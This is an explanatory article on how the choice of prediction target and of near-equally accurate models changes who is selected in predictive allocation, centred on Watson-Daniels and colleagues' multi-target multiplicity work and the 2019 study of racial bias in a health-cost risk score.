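# Jamelle Watson-Daniels and co-authors on how the choice of prediction target changes who is selected

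## Why the choice of what to predict matters

Predictive allocation means ranking people by a predicted score and giving a limited resource to those at the top. Hospitals use it to pick patients for extra care, and employers can use it to decide whom to hire. The score comes from a statistical model that a developer trains on past records to predict one recorded outcome, called the target variable (or target). The developer then applies the model to new people.

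Watson-Daniels, Barocas, Hofman and Chouldechova (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, proposed a way to measure how much the choice of target changes who gets the resource. They compared this with how much selection depends on which of several nearly equally good models of a single target the developer uses.

They start from the premise that an organisation's goal rarely specifies exactly what a model should predict. An employer filling a sales job wants the "best" applicants, but a model could predict their annual sales, how well they will work with others, or whether customers will enjoy dealing with them. Even a lender, which clearly wants to avoid defaults, has to decide how many months of missed payments count as one. A borrower who falls behind and then catches up may count as a defaulter under one rule but not under another.

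Sales figures are a proxy, a target that stands in for something that matters but that nobody records directly. A study of American health care showed that the choice of proxy can have large consequences, even though it can look like a technical detail.

### Health care costs as a proxy for health needs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial risk score that health systems across the United States use to fill high-risk care management programmes. These programmes give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. They are expensive, so places are scarce. Ideally a hospital would pick the patients who would benefit most, but estimating who would benefit is a hard causal problem. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the developer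 of this score used total medical costs in the coming year as a proxy for needs.

At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help. Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, including their scores and their later costs and health.

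Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. The score still predicted costs, its target, well. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The researchers point to barriers that poorer patients face even with insurance, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and distrust within the health system. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore give a healthier White patient the same score as a sicker Black one, even if race is left out of its inputs, as it was here.

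To gauge the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

To test the effect of changing the target, they trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data, again without race, and checked them on the remaining third. One model predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospitalisations), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. For each model, they calculated the share of each outcome in the whole test group that the top 3% of patients accounted for.

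| Target of the model | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model captures the most of the outcome it was trained to predict, but the three differ by less than five percentage points on any outcome. The Black share of the selected group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, a difference of 12.6 points. A developer who compared the models only on how well they find costly or ill patients would have seen little sign of this difference.

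A better target closed part of the gap. These shares are not directly comparable with the 46.5% from the simulation, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, while a model has to predict them in advance.

Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, but they corrected the score only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random at each level of the score. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level would have made the share 26.9%.

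The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then changed only the model's target, to one that combined health with costs, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The hospital's records are protected health information, so Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish them and instead released an artificial dataset that imitates them. Watson-Daniels and colleagues used this dataset for their case study. It gives each patient's total costs, avoidable costs and number of active chronic conditions in a given year, and any of these can be the prediction target. A model can predict them from the patient's age and sex and the previous year's illnesses, insurance claims, test results and medications. The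 dataset also includes race. Rebuilding the 2019 table from the released data gives similar but not identical figures, so results from the artificial data describe patients who resemble the hospital's and are not a direct audit of the hospital.

### Near-equally good models that disagree

The 2019 study compared three targets in one setting. Watson-Daniels and colleagues turned such comparisons into a general method by drawing on research into predictive multiplicity, which is the extent to which near-equally good models give the same person different predictions or decisions. The statistician Leo Breiman described a related problem in 2001, which he called the "Rashomon effect" after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. He was concerned that when several models fit the data equally well but imply different explanations of it, it is unclear which explanation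 is right.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, asked instead what such disagreement means for the people whom the models classify. Their method begins with a baseline model h₀, the model with the lowest error on the chosen target within some family, such as linear classifiers. The near-optimal set (or Rashomon set) is then every model h in that family for which

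R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε

where R is the share of people whom a model misclassifies and ε is a small tolerance. Some tolerance makes sense because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better in use. Two measures follow:

- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one model in the set.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose predictions change when a single model from the set replaces the baseline.

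A small example from their paper shows the difference between discrepancy and ambiguity. It has 100 people in four groups of 25, arranged so that no linear classifier can do better than getting three groups right and one wrong. Four classifiers achieve this, each failing on a different group. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. But all 100 people get a different prediction from one of the four classifiers than from the other three, so the ambiguity is 100%.

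Discrepancy also has an upper limit. When two yes-or-no classifiers disagree about a person, one of them must be wrong, so the share of disagreements cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most 2R(h₀) + ε. This limit is higher when the baseline model is less accurate.

Baseline models for predicting crime are inaccurate. Marx and colleagues used data that the news organisation ProPublica had published on COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Their baseline model, which predicted rearrest, was wrong about 32.7% of people in the training data. Among models with an error rate no more than one percentage point higher, the choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people, and switching from the baseline to a single other model could change the predictions for 17%. Across eight datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court, the share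 of people whose predictions depended on the choice of model ranged from 4% to 53%.

These figures depend on a thorough search for alternative models. For each person, the researchers used an optimisation program to find the most accurate linear classifier that reversed that person's prediction, then checked whether its error was within the tolerance. When they instead fitted 1,100 ordinary regression models with varied settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% in the COMPAS data. A developer who sees little disagreement among a few alternative models therefore cannot conclude that there is little disagreement overall.

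Many systems give a probability rather than a yes or no, and the original measures can miss large differences between these probabilities. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, show two models that make identical yes-or-no predictions and perform about equally well, yet one gives a person a risk of 9.3% and the other gives the same person 40.0%. They define a person's "viable prediction range" as the range from the lowest to the highest probability that any near-optimal model gives that person. The user sets a threshold δ for how large a change in probability counts as a conflict. Ambiguity is then the share of people whose probability changes by at least δ under at least one near-optimal model, and they redefine discrepancy with the same threshold.

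They tested seven risk prediction tasks. With ε at 1% and δ at 20 percentage points, ambiguity was 35.3% for breast cancer, 51.4% for rearrest and 95.8% for sleep apnea. Discrepancy was much lower, at 3.6%, 5.4% and 1.2%. For sleep apnea, this means that almost every patient's estimate could change by at least 20 percentage points under some near-optimal model, but no single near-optimal model changed the estimates of more than about 1 in 80 patients by that much. Overall figures also hid differences between groups. In the rearrest data, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics.

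Neither of these papers limits how many people a model may select. The 2023 paper adds that limit with a measure called top-κ ambiguity, where κ is the number of places. Its bigger change is that it varies the prediction target, which all the earlier measures hold fixed.

### Whether a new target means a new task

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, defined a learning problem as "the prediction of a pre-defined target" and counted every later choice, such as the input features or the type of model, as a possible source of multiplicity. They accepted that similar problems arise when someone turns a vague goal into a specific target, but placed these outside their scope. This exclusion is reasonable because multiplicity is about models that do the same task equally well, and predicting costs is a different task from predicting chronic illness.

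The 2023 paper, which Barocas also co-wrote, treats the allocation as the task. A hospital with places in a care programme needs to rank patients, and it uses the forecast to do so. If a model that predicts costs and a model that predicts chronic conditions can both help to fill the places sensibly, they serve the same task, and the hospital's freedom to choose between them also counts as multiplicity. The same reasoning applies to the index model, which takes a weighted average of the predictions for several targets.

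This seems to describe accurately what hospitals and employers are doing, but it makes it harder to decide which models are good enough. With one target, a model is good enough if its error is within ε of the baseline. Different targets have no common error rate, so someone has to judge whether each target is an acceptable basis for the decision. Watson-Daniels and colleagues say they have in mind cases where no target is clearly preferable.

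The health care data are a slightly awkward example of a choice between justifiable targets, because many readers took the 2019 study as a warning against predicting costs. If costs are the wrong target, then a change in who gets selected after dropping them corrects a mistake. But Obermeyer and colleagues, who wrote the study, called costs a reasonable choice, since the programme exists partly to reduce them, and thought that any of the three targets could be justified.

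Black and colleagues had questioned how a lender can justify refusing a loan to an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have approved. The same concern applies to the choice of prediction target. A patient who misses out on a care programme can ask why the hospital predicted costs instead of illness.

Watson-Daniels's work centres on such questions. She studied physics and Africana studies at Brown University, then began graduate school at Harvard in applied physics before switching to machine learning. She wrote the 2023 paper as an intern at Microsoft Research and received her doctorate in applied mathematics in 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jamelle Watson-Daniels* page lists her as a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory.

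Watson-Daniels's dissertation, *The Roads Not Taken* (2024), collects her papers on multiplicity. In its last project, the people whose predictions change when a developer updates a model overlap considerably with those whose predictions vary across near-optimal models. The title comes from a comparison with a traveller, whose choice of route an outsider can judge better after seeing the alternatives. Researchers who study "recourse" ask what a rejected applicant could change to get a different result. Watson-Daniels asks whether the developers could have made a different, equally defensible choice that would have changed the result, and argues that they owe the people affected an account of the alternatives they passed over. A doctor who knew that a patient's prediction varied across near-optimal models could re-examine the case, and a lender in the same position might find a refusal hard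 to defend.

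## Measuring how much selection depends on the model when places are limited

The ambiguity measure of Marx and colleagues is the share of people whose yes-or-no prediction changes under at least one near-optimal model. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that this share can be high simply because the models select different numbers of people. Suppose a baseline model marks 30 of 1,000 patients as high risk. A near-optimal model ranks the patients in the same order but has a lower cut-off and marks 80. The two models disagree about 50 patients, so ambiguity is at least 5%. Yet a hospital with 30 places would enrol the same 30 patients with either model.

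To remove this effect, Watson-Daniels and colleagues compare models at the same number of places, κ. Each model h gives every person a score, and the κ people with the highest scores get a place. Let Topᵢ(h) be 1 if person i gets a place under model h and 0 if not. A person is flippable if this value differs between the baseline model h₀ and at least one near-optimal model. There are two versions of top-κ ambiguity:

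- The "all" version is the number of flippable people divided by everyone in the sample: (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[Topᵢ(h) ≠ Topᵢ(h₀)].
- The "top" version is the number of people who have a place under the baseline but lose it under at least one near-optimal model, divided by κ: (1/κ) Σᵢ maxₕ Topᵢ(h₀)(1 − Topᵢ(h)).

The "all" and "top" versions can give very different figures for the same situation. Suppose that 12 of the 30 patients with a place could lose it under some near-optimal model, and that 28 of the other 970 could gain one. The "all" version is then 40 out of 1,000, or 4%, while the "top" version is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The 12 and the 28 can differ because, although any single model brings in as many people as it removes, different models can replace the same patient with different outsiders. When places are scarce, the "all" version can be small even if a large part of the list could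 change, so a figure for top-κ ambiguity is hard to interpret without its denominator.

### The near-optimal set for linear regression

Both versions require searching through infinitely many near-optimal models. Watson-Daniels and colleagues show how to do this for linear regression, where a model is a list of coefficients w and a person with features x gets the score xᵀw. The error is the residual sum of squares, RSS(w) = ‖y − Xw‖², where each row of X holds one person's features and y holds the recorded target values.

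They first replace the features with linear combinations of the originals so that the columns of X are orthonormal, which means that XᵀX is the identity matrix. A linear model can still make the same predictions, so everyone's possible ranks stay the same.

The near-optimal set then has a simple shape. The baseline's residuals, y − Xw₀, are orthogonal to every column of X, so the cross term vanishes when the square is expanded:

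RSS(w) = ‖(y − Xw₀) − X(w − w₀)‖² = RSS(w₀) + ‖X(w − w₀)‖²

= RSS(w₀) + ‖w − w₀‖²

A model's error is therefore within ε of the baseline's exactly when ‖w − w₀‖² ≤ ε, so the near-optimal set is a ball of radius √ε around the baseline coefficients. The error is summed over people, not averaged, so a tolerance of 1% of the baseline's error means setting ε = 0.01 × RSS(w₀).

### Finding a person's best and worst rank

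Checking whether someone is flippable requires only one extreme of their rank within this ball. A person without a place under the baseline is flippable if their best possible rank is κ or better, and a person with a place is flippable if their worst possible rank is worse than κ.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues find these ranks with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take any value and others must be whole numbers. The coefficients w can take any value in the ball. For each rival j of person i, there is also a pair of indicators that must be 0 or 1: I(j>i) is 1 if the rival ranks higher, and I(i>j) is 1 if person i does. The program minimises or maximises the sum of I(j>i) over all rivals, which is person i's rank minus one. It does so under four constraints:

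- I(j>i) + I(i>j) = 1
- (xⱼ − xᵢ)ᵀw ≤ M · I(j>i)
- (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀw ≤ M · I(i>j)
- ‖w − w₀‖² ≤ ε

M is a constant at least as large as any gap between two people's scores. If the rival scores higher than person i, the left side of the second constraint is positive, which forces I(j>i) to be 1. The constraint then has no further effect, because no gap exceeds M. The third constraint does the same when person i scores higher. If the two scores tie, either indicator can be 1, so the program breaks the tie whichever way favours its objective.

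The earlier methods found a candidate model first and then checked its error. Here the last constraint limits the search to near-optimal models from the start. The disadvantage is that this method requires solving a separate program for each person, and each program needs a pair of indicators for every rival. Two shortcuts avoid solving most of these programs.

One shortcut uses a limit on how far the gap between two people's scores can move. The gap between person i and rival j under any model w is (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀw. This equals the gap under the baseline plus (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ(w − w₀). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the added term is at most the distance between the two people's features times the distance between the two models, so

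gap under w ≤ gap under w₀ + √ε · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Suppose √ε is 0.5 and a person scores 0.3 below a rival under the baseline. If their features are 0.8 apart, the bound is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.1, so overtaking is possible. If their features are 0.5 apart, the bound is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05, and the rival stays ahead under every near-optimal model. Linear models give similar scores to people with similar features, so the order of two such people is harder to reverse.

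If at least κ rivals are certain to stay ahead of someone, that person can never get a place, and there is no need to run the program. But a person may also be unable to get a place when fewer than κ rivals are certain to stay ahead. For example, someone in 12th position who needs to reach 10th might be able to overtake one rival under one model and a second rival under another, but not both under the same model.

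The other shortcut looks for a model that gives the person a place. Within the ball, person i's score is highest at

w* = w₀ + √ε · xᵢ/‖xᵢ‖

where it exceeds the baseline score by √ε‖xᵢ‖. If the person gets a place under w*, they are flippable and again the program is unnecessary. If not, the question stays open, because w* also raises the scores of rivals who resemble the person. Some other model might raise this person's score by less but hold the rivals back. The program has to run only for people whom neither shortcut settles.

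Watson-Daniels and colleagues state both shortcuts only for people without a place under the baseline, but the same reasoning works in reverse for those who have one. A person keeps their place under every near-optimal model if fewer than κ rivals can ever match their score. To look for a model under which they lose it, one can try the model that minimises their score, w₀ − √ε · xᵢ/‖xᵢ‖. The "top" version of ambiguity concerns only people with a place, so even without shortcuts it needs only κ runs of the program.

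### Three slips in the printed method

Anyone who implements the method from the published paper should correct three slips:

- Proposition 3.5 gives the near-optimal set as ‖w − w₀‖ ≤ ε, without the square. With ε = 0.25, this makes the radius 0.25 when it should be 0.5, so the search misses many near-optimal models. When ε is above 1, the printed ball is too large. The paper's appendix and the program itself have the correct form.
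- Constraint (4c), the third in the list above, is printed with I(j>i) on the right, the same indicator as in (4b). It needs the opposite one, I(i>j). As printed, any difference between the two scores forces I(j>i) to be 1, so the program counts the rival as ahead even when the rival is behind. Every person with a place would then have a worst rank of last. The paper's later program for several targets has the correct indicator.
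- The constant M is printed as √(‖w₀‖² + ε) times the largest feature distance between any two people. Its proof assumes that ‖w‖² is never more than ‖w₀‖² + ‖w − w₀‖², which is false. Take w₀ = (1, 0), ε = 1 and w = (2, 0). This w is in the near-optimal set because it is exactly 1 away from w₀, but its length is 2, while the printed factor is √2, or about 1.41. The safe factor is ‖w₀‖ + √ε, which gives 2 here.

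If M is too small, the program can exclude near-optimal models that score two people far apart. It may then miss a model that would flip someone, and so understate ambiguity. The printed value of M will often be large enough, because it uses the largest feature distance in the whole sample. Constraint (4c) as printed would have counted every selected patient as flippable. The reported ambiguity is far lower than that, so the published results cannot have come from the printed constraint.

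### What a count of flippable people shows

Top-κ ambiguity is a worst-case measure because it counts a person as flippable if at least one near-optimal model changes their result from the baseline. In the example above, the person 0.3 behind a rival at a feature distance of 0.8 overtakes only if the coefficients move at least three quarters of the way to the edge of the ball in one specific direction. The models that do this fill about 7% of the ball when there are two coefficients and less than 0.2% when there are ten.

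Different models can also flip different people, so a single model may not change the outcome for everyone counted. The earlier work addresses this with discrepancy, but Watson-Daniels and colleagues do not define a version of it for a fixed number of places. A natural version would be the largest number of the κ places that go to different people under a single near-optimal model.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that typical disagreement between models can be much smaller than the worst case. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Using data on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, they built simple scoring models that add up whole-number points for 43 features. They then searched for models with similar accuracy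 and similarly small differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, and found 78 with a tolerance of one percentage point.

Singh and Castillo tested these on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models drawn at random from the 78 gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. They also proved a lower limit on average agreement for any set of models with a given average error. Agreement is lowest when the models' errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. For 78 models that each misclassify 35% of people, roughly the error rate of their basic scoring model, the limit is about 54%. Actual agreement was much higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people, even though their points for individual features varied widely. Most disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off.

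The amount of disagreement in these results also depends on how it is measured. On average, two models give different predictions for 9% of people, but roughly 30% of people get a different prediction from at least one of the 78 models. The second figure corresponds to ambiguity. Even 30% may be too low, because Singh and Castillo examined only the models that their search returned. They did not test whether some other acceptable model could change a given person's prediction, as Watson-Daniels and colleagues do with their program. Singh and Castillo also limited differences between groups and required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's risk score, and these extra requirements may have reduced disagreement.

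Their remedy for the remaining disagreement is to give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns. Compared with the basic scoring model, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. This policy is possible because any number of prisoners can be rated low risk. A hospital with κ places cannot give every patient the benefit of their best rank, because more than κ patients may rank in the top κ under at least one model.

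Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) build on top-κ ambiguity but focus on a different limitation, which is that near-optimal models may cover too few of the alternatives an organisation has. When more people qualify than there are places, many allocations can do equally well. Suppose 32 of 100 people qualify for 25 places, and helping any of the 32 is equally valuable. There are then about 3.4 million equally good ways to fill the places, and each qualified person gets a place in most of them.

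Near-optimal models may produce only some of these allocations. Researchers usually cannot list every such model, so they sample models with similar accuracy on training or validation data. Jain and colleagues point out that this accuracy differs from how useful a model is when places are scarce. Squared error, for example, depends on predictions for everyone, including the many people far from the cut-off. A low count of flippable people may therefore mean only that the sampled models make the same errors, and it does not establish that the people who always miss out have a weaker claim.

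Jain and colleagues also dispute the word "arbitrary", which is common in this field. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi, 2025) surveys research on multiplicity as a way of studying arbitrariness, and Watson-Daniels and colleagues call a decision "non-arbitrary" if it is the same under every acceptable model. There is good reason to be careful with the word, because a flippable patient's rank still follows from that patient's records, by a rule that predicts the target almost as well as the best one available, so it is not like the result of a lottery. The choice of one near-optimal model over another may, however, lack a justification. An organisation could justify that choice, for instance by picking the model that is easiest to explain, but the patient would still be flippable.

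A flipped rank also matters only if it changes the final decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does at a highly selective American university. They trained two models of about equal accuracy to predict whether an applicant would be admitted, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two. Admissions officers saw the prediction as a score from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show, and the officers did not know which model it came from.

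The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Among these 14,305 people, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 (p = 0.21), so the effect was not statistically significant. The effect also did not grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened. Applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model were more likely to be admitted, and the estimate for them was −0.5 percentage points.

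The experiment rules out a large effect, but not a smaller one that would still matter to applicants. The university admitted 5.44% of applicants overall, and about 4% of those who were shown the lower of two differing scores. An effect of about 1.1 percentage points, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, would raise a 4% chance of admission by more than a quarter. The models differed in their training data, so the result may not apply when models disagree for other reasons.

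The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the score only as a rough guide to where they should direct their attention. No score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the officers gave the scores little weight or relied on them but discounted small differences. At the hospital in the 2019 study, by contrast, a high enough score qualified a patient by itself. Near such a cut-off, a different model can change who qualifies before a doctor has considered the case.

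## Measuring how much selection depends on the target

Watson-Daniels and colleagues measure how much selection depends on the target by combining the predictions for several targets in a weighted average and counting the people who are selected under some weights but not others. Top-κ ambiguity instead measures how much selection depends on the model when the target is fixed.

Someone first has to decide which targets to include. Adding a target can never lower the count, because giving the new target a weight of zero reproduces every earlier combination. A target with little relevance to the goal can therefore make selection look more arbitrary than it is.

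### Deciding which targets to include

People may favour targets that are easy to predict over targets that fit the goal. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested this in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* with 48 students who had some training in machine learning. Each participant chose a target for models meant to identify students whose academic performance or mental health had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic. A survey supplied ten yes-or-no outcomes for each task, and participants could use one outcome or join two with "or", which gave 55 candidate targets. Software quickly trained a model for any candidate and showed its sensitivity, which is the percentage of students meeting the chosen definition that the model correctly identified.

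Participants who received no recommendations began with relevant targets but drifted towards ones with higher sensitivity. Both they and the participants whose software recommended the best-predicted targets ended up with less relevant targets than participants who saw a relevance score for each candidate. A language model calculated this score from the wording of the target and the goal. Participants rated their own choices "moderately relevant" whichever version of the software they used, so they do not seem to have noticed the drift.

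Experts may be less likely than students with 15 minutes for a simplified task to favour a target because models predict it well. An organisation could still guard against this by agreeing on relevant targets before anyone sees how well models predict them. Accuracy also matters, though. Guo and colleagues note that doctors would ideally predict sepsis 12 hours before it begins, but a model that predicts it 3 or 6 hours ahead may be reliable enough to be more useful.

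Even a single agreed outcome can give several possible targets if some of the records are missing. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) examines 2,676 patients at an American hospital whom doctors had resuscitated after cardiac arrest. The hospital withdrew life-sustaining treatment from 1,650 of them, who then died, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered. The researchers trained models with ten ways of handling these unknown outcomes. One assumed that every withdrawal was correct, another left these patients out of the training data, and a third used the most optimistic of three experts' estimates.

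All ten models did about equally well on patients with known outcomes. Their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who recovered above a random patient who did not, was between 0.921 and 0.927. But among the patients with unknown outcomes, 323 (19.6%) had a predicted chance of recovery of 1% or less under one model and more than 10% under another. Doctors often use 1% as a threshold when deciding whether to continue treatment, and the share of these patients at or below it ranged from 0.6% to 52.0% across the models. Seventy-four of these patients ranked in the bottom third under one model and the top third under another.

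Researchers cannot use accuracy to choose among these ten targets, because they can measure it only on patients whose outcomes are known. Averaging the ten would require deciding how much to trust each one, since they are competing guesses about the same fact, recovery. This differs from averaging costs and chronic illness, where a hospital may care about both and can set the weights by how much each matters. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest instead predicting something that doctors can observe and use, such as how experts judged similar cases.

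### Combining the predictions

Once the targets are chosen, a developer trains a separate model for each one. Let ŷₖ(x) be the prediction for target k for a person with features x. The index model gives that person the score

ŷ(x; α) = Σₖ αₖ ŷₖ(x)

where the weights αₖ are non-negative and sum to one. Putting all the weight on one target gives the ordinary model of that target.

The predictions first need a common scale, because costs run to thousands of dollars while counts of chronic conditions are in single digits. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, or converting predictions to percentiles, and they warn that this choice influences the results. Dividing a target's predictions by a constant changes who is selected at a given weight, but not which rankings are possible across all weights, because different weights can undo the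 division. Percentiles discard how far apart people's predictions are, so they can change which rankings are possible.

The index variable approach averages the recorded outcomes first and trains one model to predict the result. For linear regression, the two approaches coincide. The predictions for outcomes y are Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ depends only on the features, so

H(Σₖ αₖ yₖ) = Σₖ αₖ Hyₖ = Σₖ αₖ ŷₖ

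The left side is the prediction for the index variable, and the right side is the index model. The equality requires the same people and features for every target. It fails for methods such as random forests, whose predictions are not a fixed linear function of the outcomes. The practical advantage of the index model is that a developer can change the weights without retraining.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a form of index model since 2020 to help decide who gets supportive housing. The county's Department of Human Services says on its page *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023) that referrals exceed places every year. The version that Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe added three predictions for the 12 months after a person's assessment: an inpatient mental health stay, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits.

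The county has since added homelessness as a target, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026). Homelessness now has half the weight, and each of the other targets has one sixth. The tool converts the predictions to points to put them on a common scale. A score of 20 on the homelessness model becomes 15 points, while a 20 on any other model becomes 5.

The old and new versions do about equally well on two of the original targets. Among people scoring 8 to 10, 28% had a jail booking and 34% had four or more emergency room visits under either version. The share who became homeless rose from 41% to 56% under the new version. But the share of women fell from 30% to 23% among single people with the top score, and from 83% to 71% among families with high scores. Allegheny County DHS attributes the drop to men's higher risk of homelessness (38%, compared with 26%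 for women). The update also used newer training data and a different training method, so the new target may not explain the whole change. The county concludes that the update does not substantially shift who gets housing, which seems inconsistent with these figures for women.

### An example with four people

Multi-target ambiguity is the share of people whose selection differs between at least two sets of weights:

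(1/n) Σᵢ max 1[Topᵢ(α) ≠ Topᵢ(α′)]

where the maximum is over all pairs of weights α and α′, and Topᵢ(α) is 1 if person i gets a place under weights α. In the example below, w is the weight on the first target and 1 − w is the weight on the second.

| Person | Prediction for first target | Prediction for second target | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | −1 | 3w − 1 |
| Ben | −1 | 2 | 2 − 3w |
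| Cy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dee | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If there is only one place, Ben gets it when w is below about 0.37, Ana gets it when w is above about 0.63, and Cy gets it in between. Three of the four people are flippable, so the ambiguity is 75%. Someone who compared only the two single-target models would find Ana and Ben but miss Cy, who does well on both targets without leading on either.

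With two places, Cy is always selected, because Ana and Ben never both score above 0.9. The other place goes to Ben when w is below 0.5 and to Ana when it is above. Dee is never selected, because Cy and at least one of Ana and Ben always score higher. The ambiguity is now 50%.

A small change to the example shows why percentiles can matter. Suppose Cy's predictions were 0.45 for both targets. If there were only one place, Cy would never get it, because either Ana or Ben always scores at least 0.5. But Cy would rank second on both targets, while Ana and Ben would each rank first on one and last on the other. If the developer averaged the ranks with equal weights, Cy would get the place with an average rank of 2, against 2.5 for Ana and Ben.

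### Searching over all the weights

When there are many people and three or more targets, Watson-Daniels and colleagues use a mixed-integer program to find each person's best and worst rank. It uses the same indicators for who ranks ahead of whom as their program for one target, but it varies the weights and keeps the trained models fixed. It is simpler because it has only one continuous variable per target and every constraint is linear.

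The program makes the weights sum to one indirectly, by requiring a sum between 0.1 and 1 and adding a bonus of half the sum to the objective (or subtracting it when minimising). Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged but changes the bonus, so the optimal weights always sum to one. The bonus is at most 0.5, less than one rank, so it never changes the best or worst rank. The lower limit of 0.1 excludes weights that are all zero, which would tie everyone.

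A person is flippable if their best rank is κ or better and their worst rank is worse than κ. The paper prints the second condition as "at least κ", which wrongly includes people whose worst rank is exactly κ, who always get a place. In the example with two places, Cy's best rank is 1 and worst rank is 2, so the printed condition would count Cy as flippable and give an ambiguity of 75% instead of 50%.

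The paper's appendix also has a shortcut for identifying people who can never get a place, but as printed it cannot rule anyone out. The shortcut starts with a person's score minus a rival's under one set of weights, then adds the absolute difference between their predictions for each target. A negative total would prove that the rival always scores higher, but the total is never negative. For Dee and Cy, it is −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, even though Cy always scores higher.

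A simpler test can rule some people out. A rival stays ahead of someone under all weights exactly when the rival has the higher prediction for every target, and anyone with at least κ such rivals can never get a place. Only Cy beats Dee on both targets, so the test rules Dee out when there is one place, but with two places the full program is needed to determine whether Dee can get one.

A second shortcut checks whether each person would get a place with all the weight on the target for which their prediction is highest. This maximises their score, but it can still miss people who could be selected, as a comparison of single targets can. When there is one place, Cy scores 0.9 under any weights but wins only when the weights are mixed, so the shortcut misses Cy.

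### Comparing targets with near-optimal models

Watson-Daniels and colleagues then compared the two kinds of ambiguity on the artificial patient records from the 2019 study of health care costs. They used 1,000 patients, 40 places and linear regression. For each of the three targets, they calculated top-κ ambiguity with error tolerances of up to 2.5% of the baseline model's error. This ambiguity rose quickly with the tolerance and then levelled off, slightly above 2% for total costs and just above 1% for active chronic conditions. Multi-target ambiguity across all weightings of the three targets was nearly 5%.

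The text describes the single-target percentages as the "top" version of ambiguity, which divides by the number of places, but the figure in Watson-Daniels's dissertation is labelled "all", which means dividing by everyone in the sample. Only "all" fits the numbers, because one person out of 40 is already 2.5%. The results therefore correspond to just over 20 flippable patients for total costs, just over 10 for chronic conditions, and just under 50 when the weights vary, which are large numbers for a programme with 40 places.

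Unlike the multi-target count, the single-target count uses a baseline, but the two are still compatible. If two near-optimal models disagree about a patient, one of them must disagree with the baseline, so counting disagreements between any two near-optimal models would give the same single-target result.

More importantly, the single-target models have to stay within an error tolerance, while the weights can take any values. Watson-Daniels and colleagues say that a near-optimal set does not extend naturally to several targets because there is no baseline model across them. This is reasonable, but it means a model can count as acceptable in one half of the comparison and not in the other. A hospital that cared only about predicting costs might reject the chronic conditions model, which was worse at finding costly patients in the 2019 study, but the multi-target count includes it.

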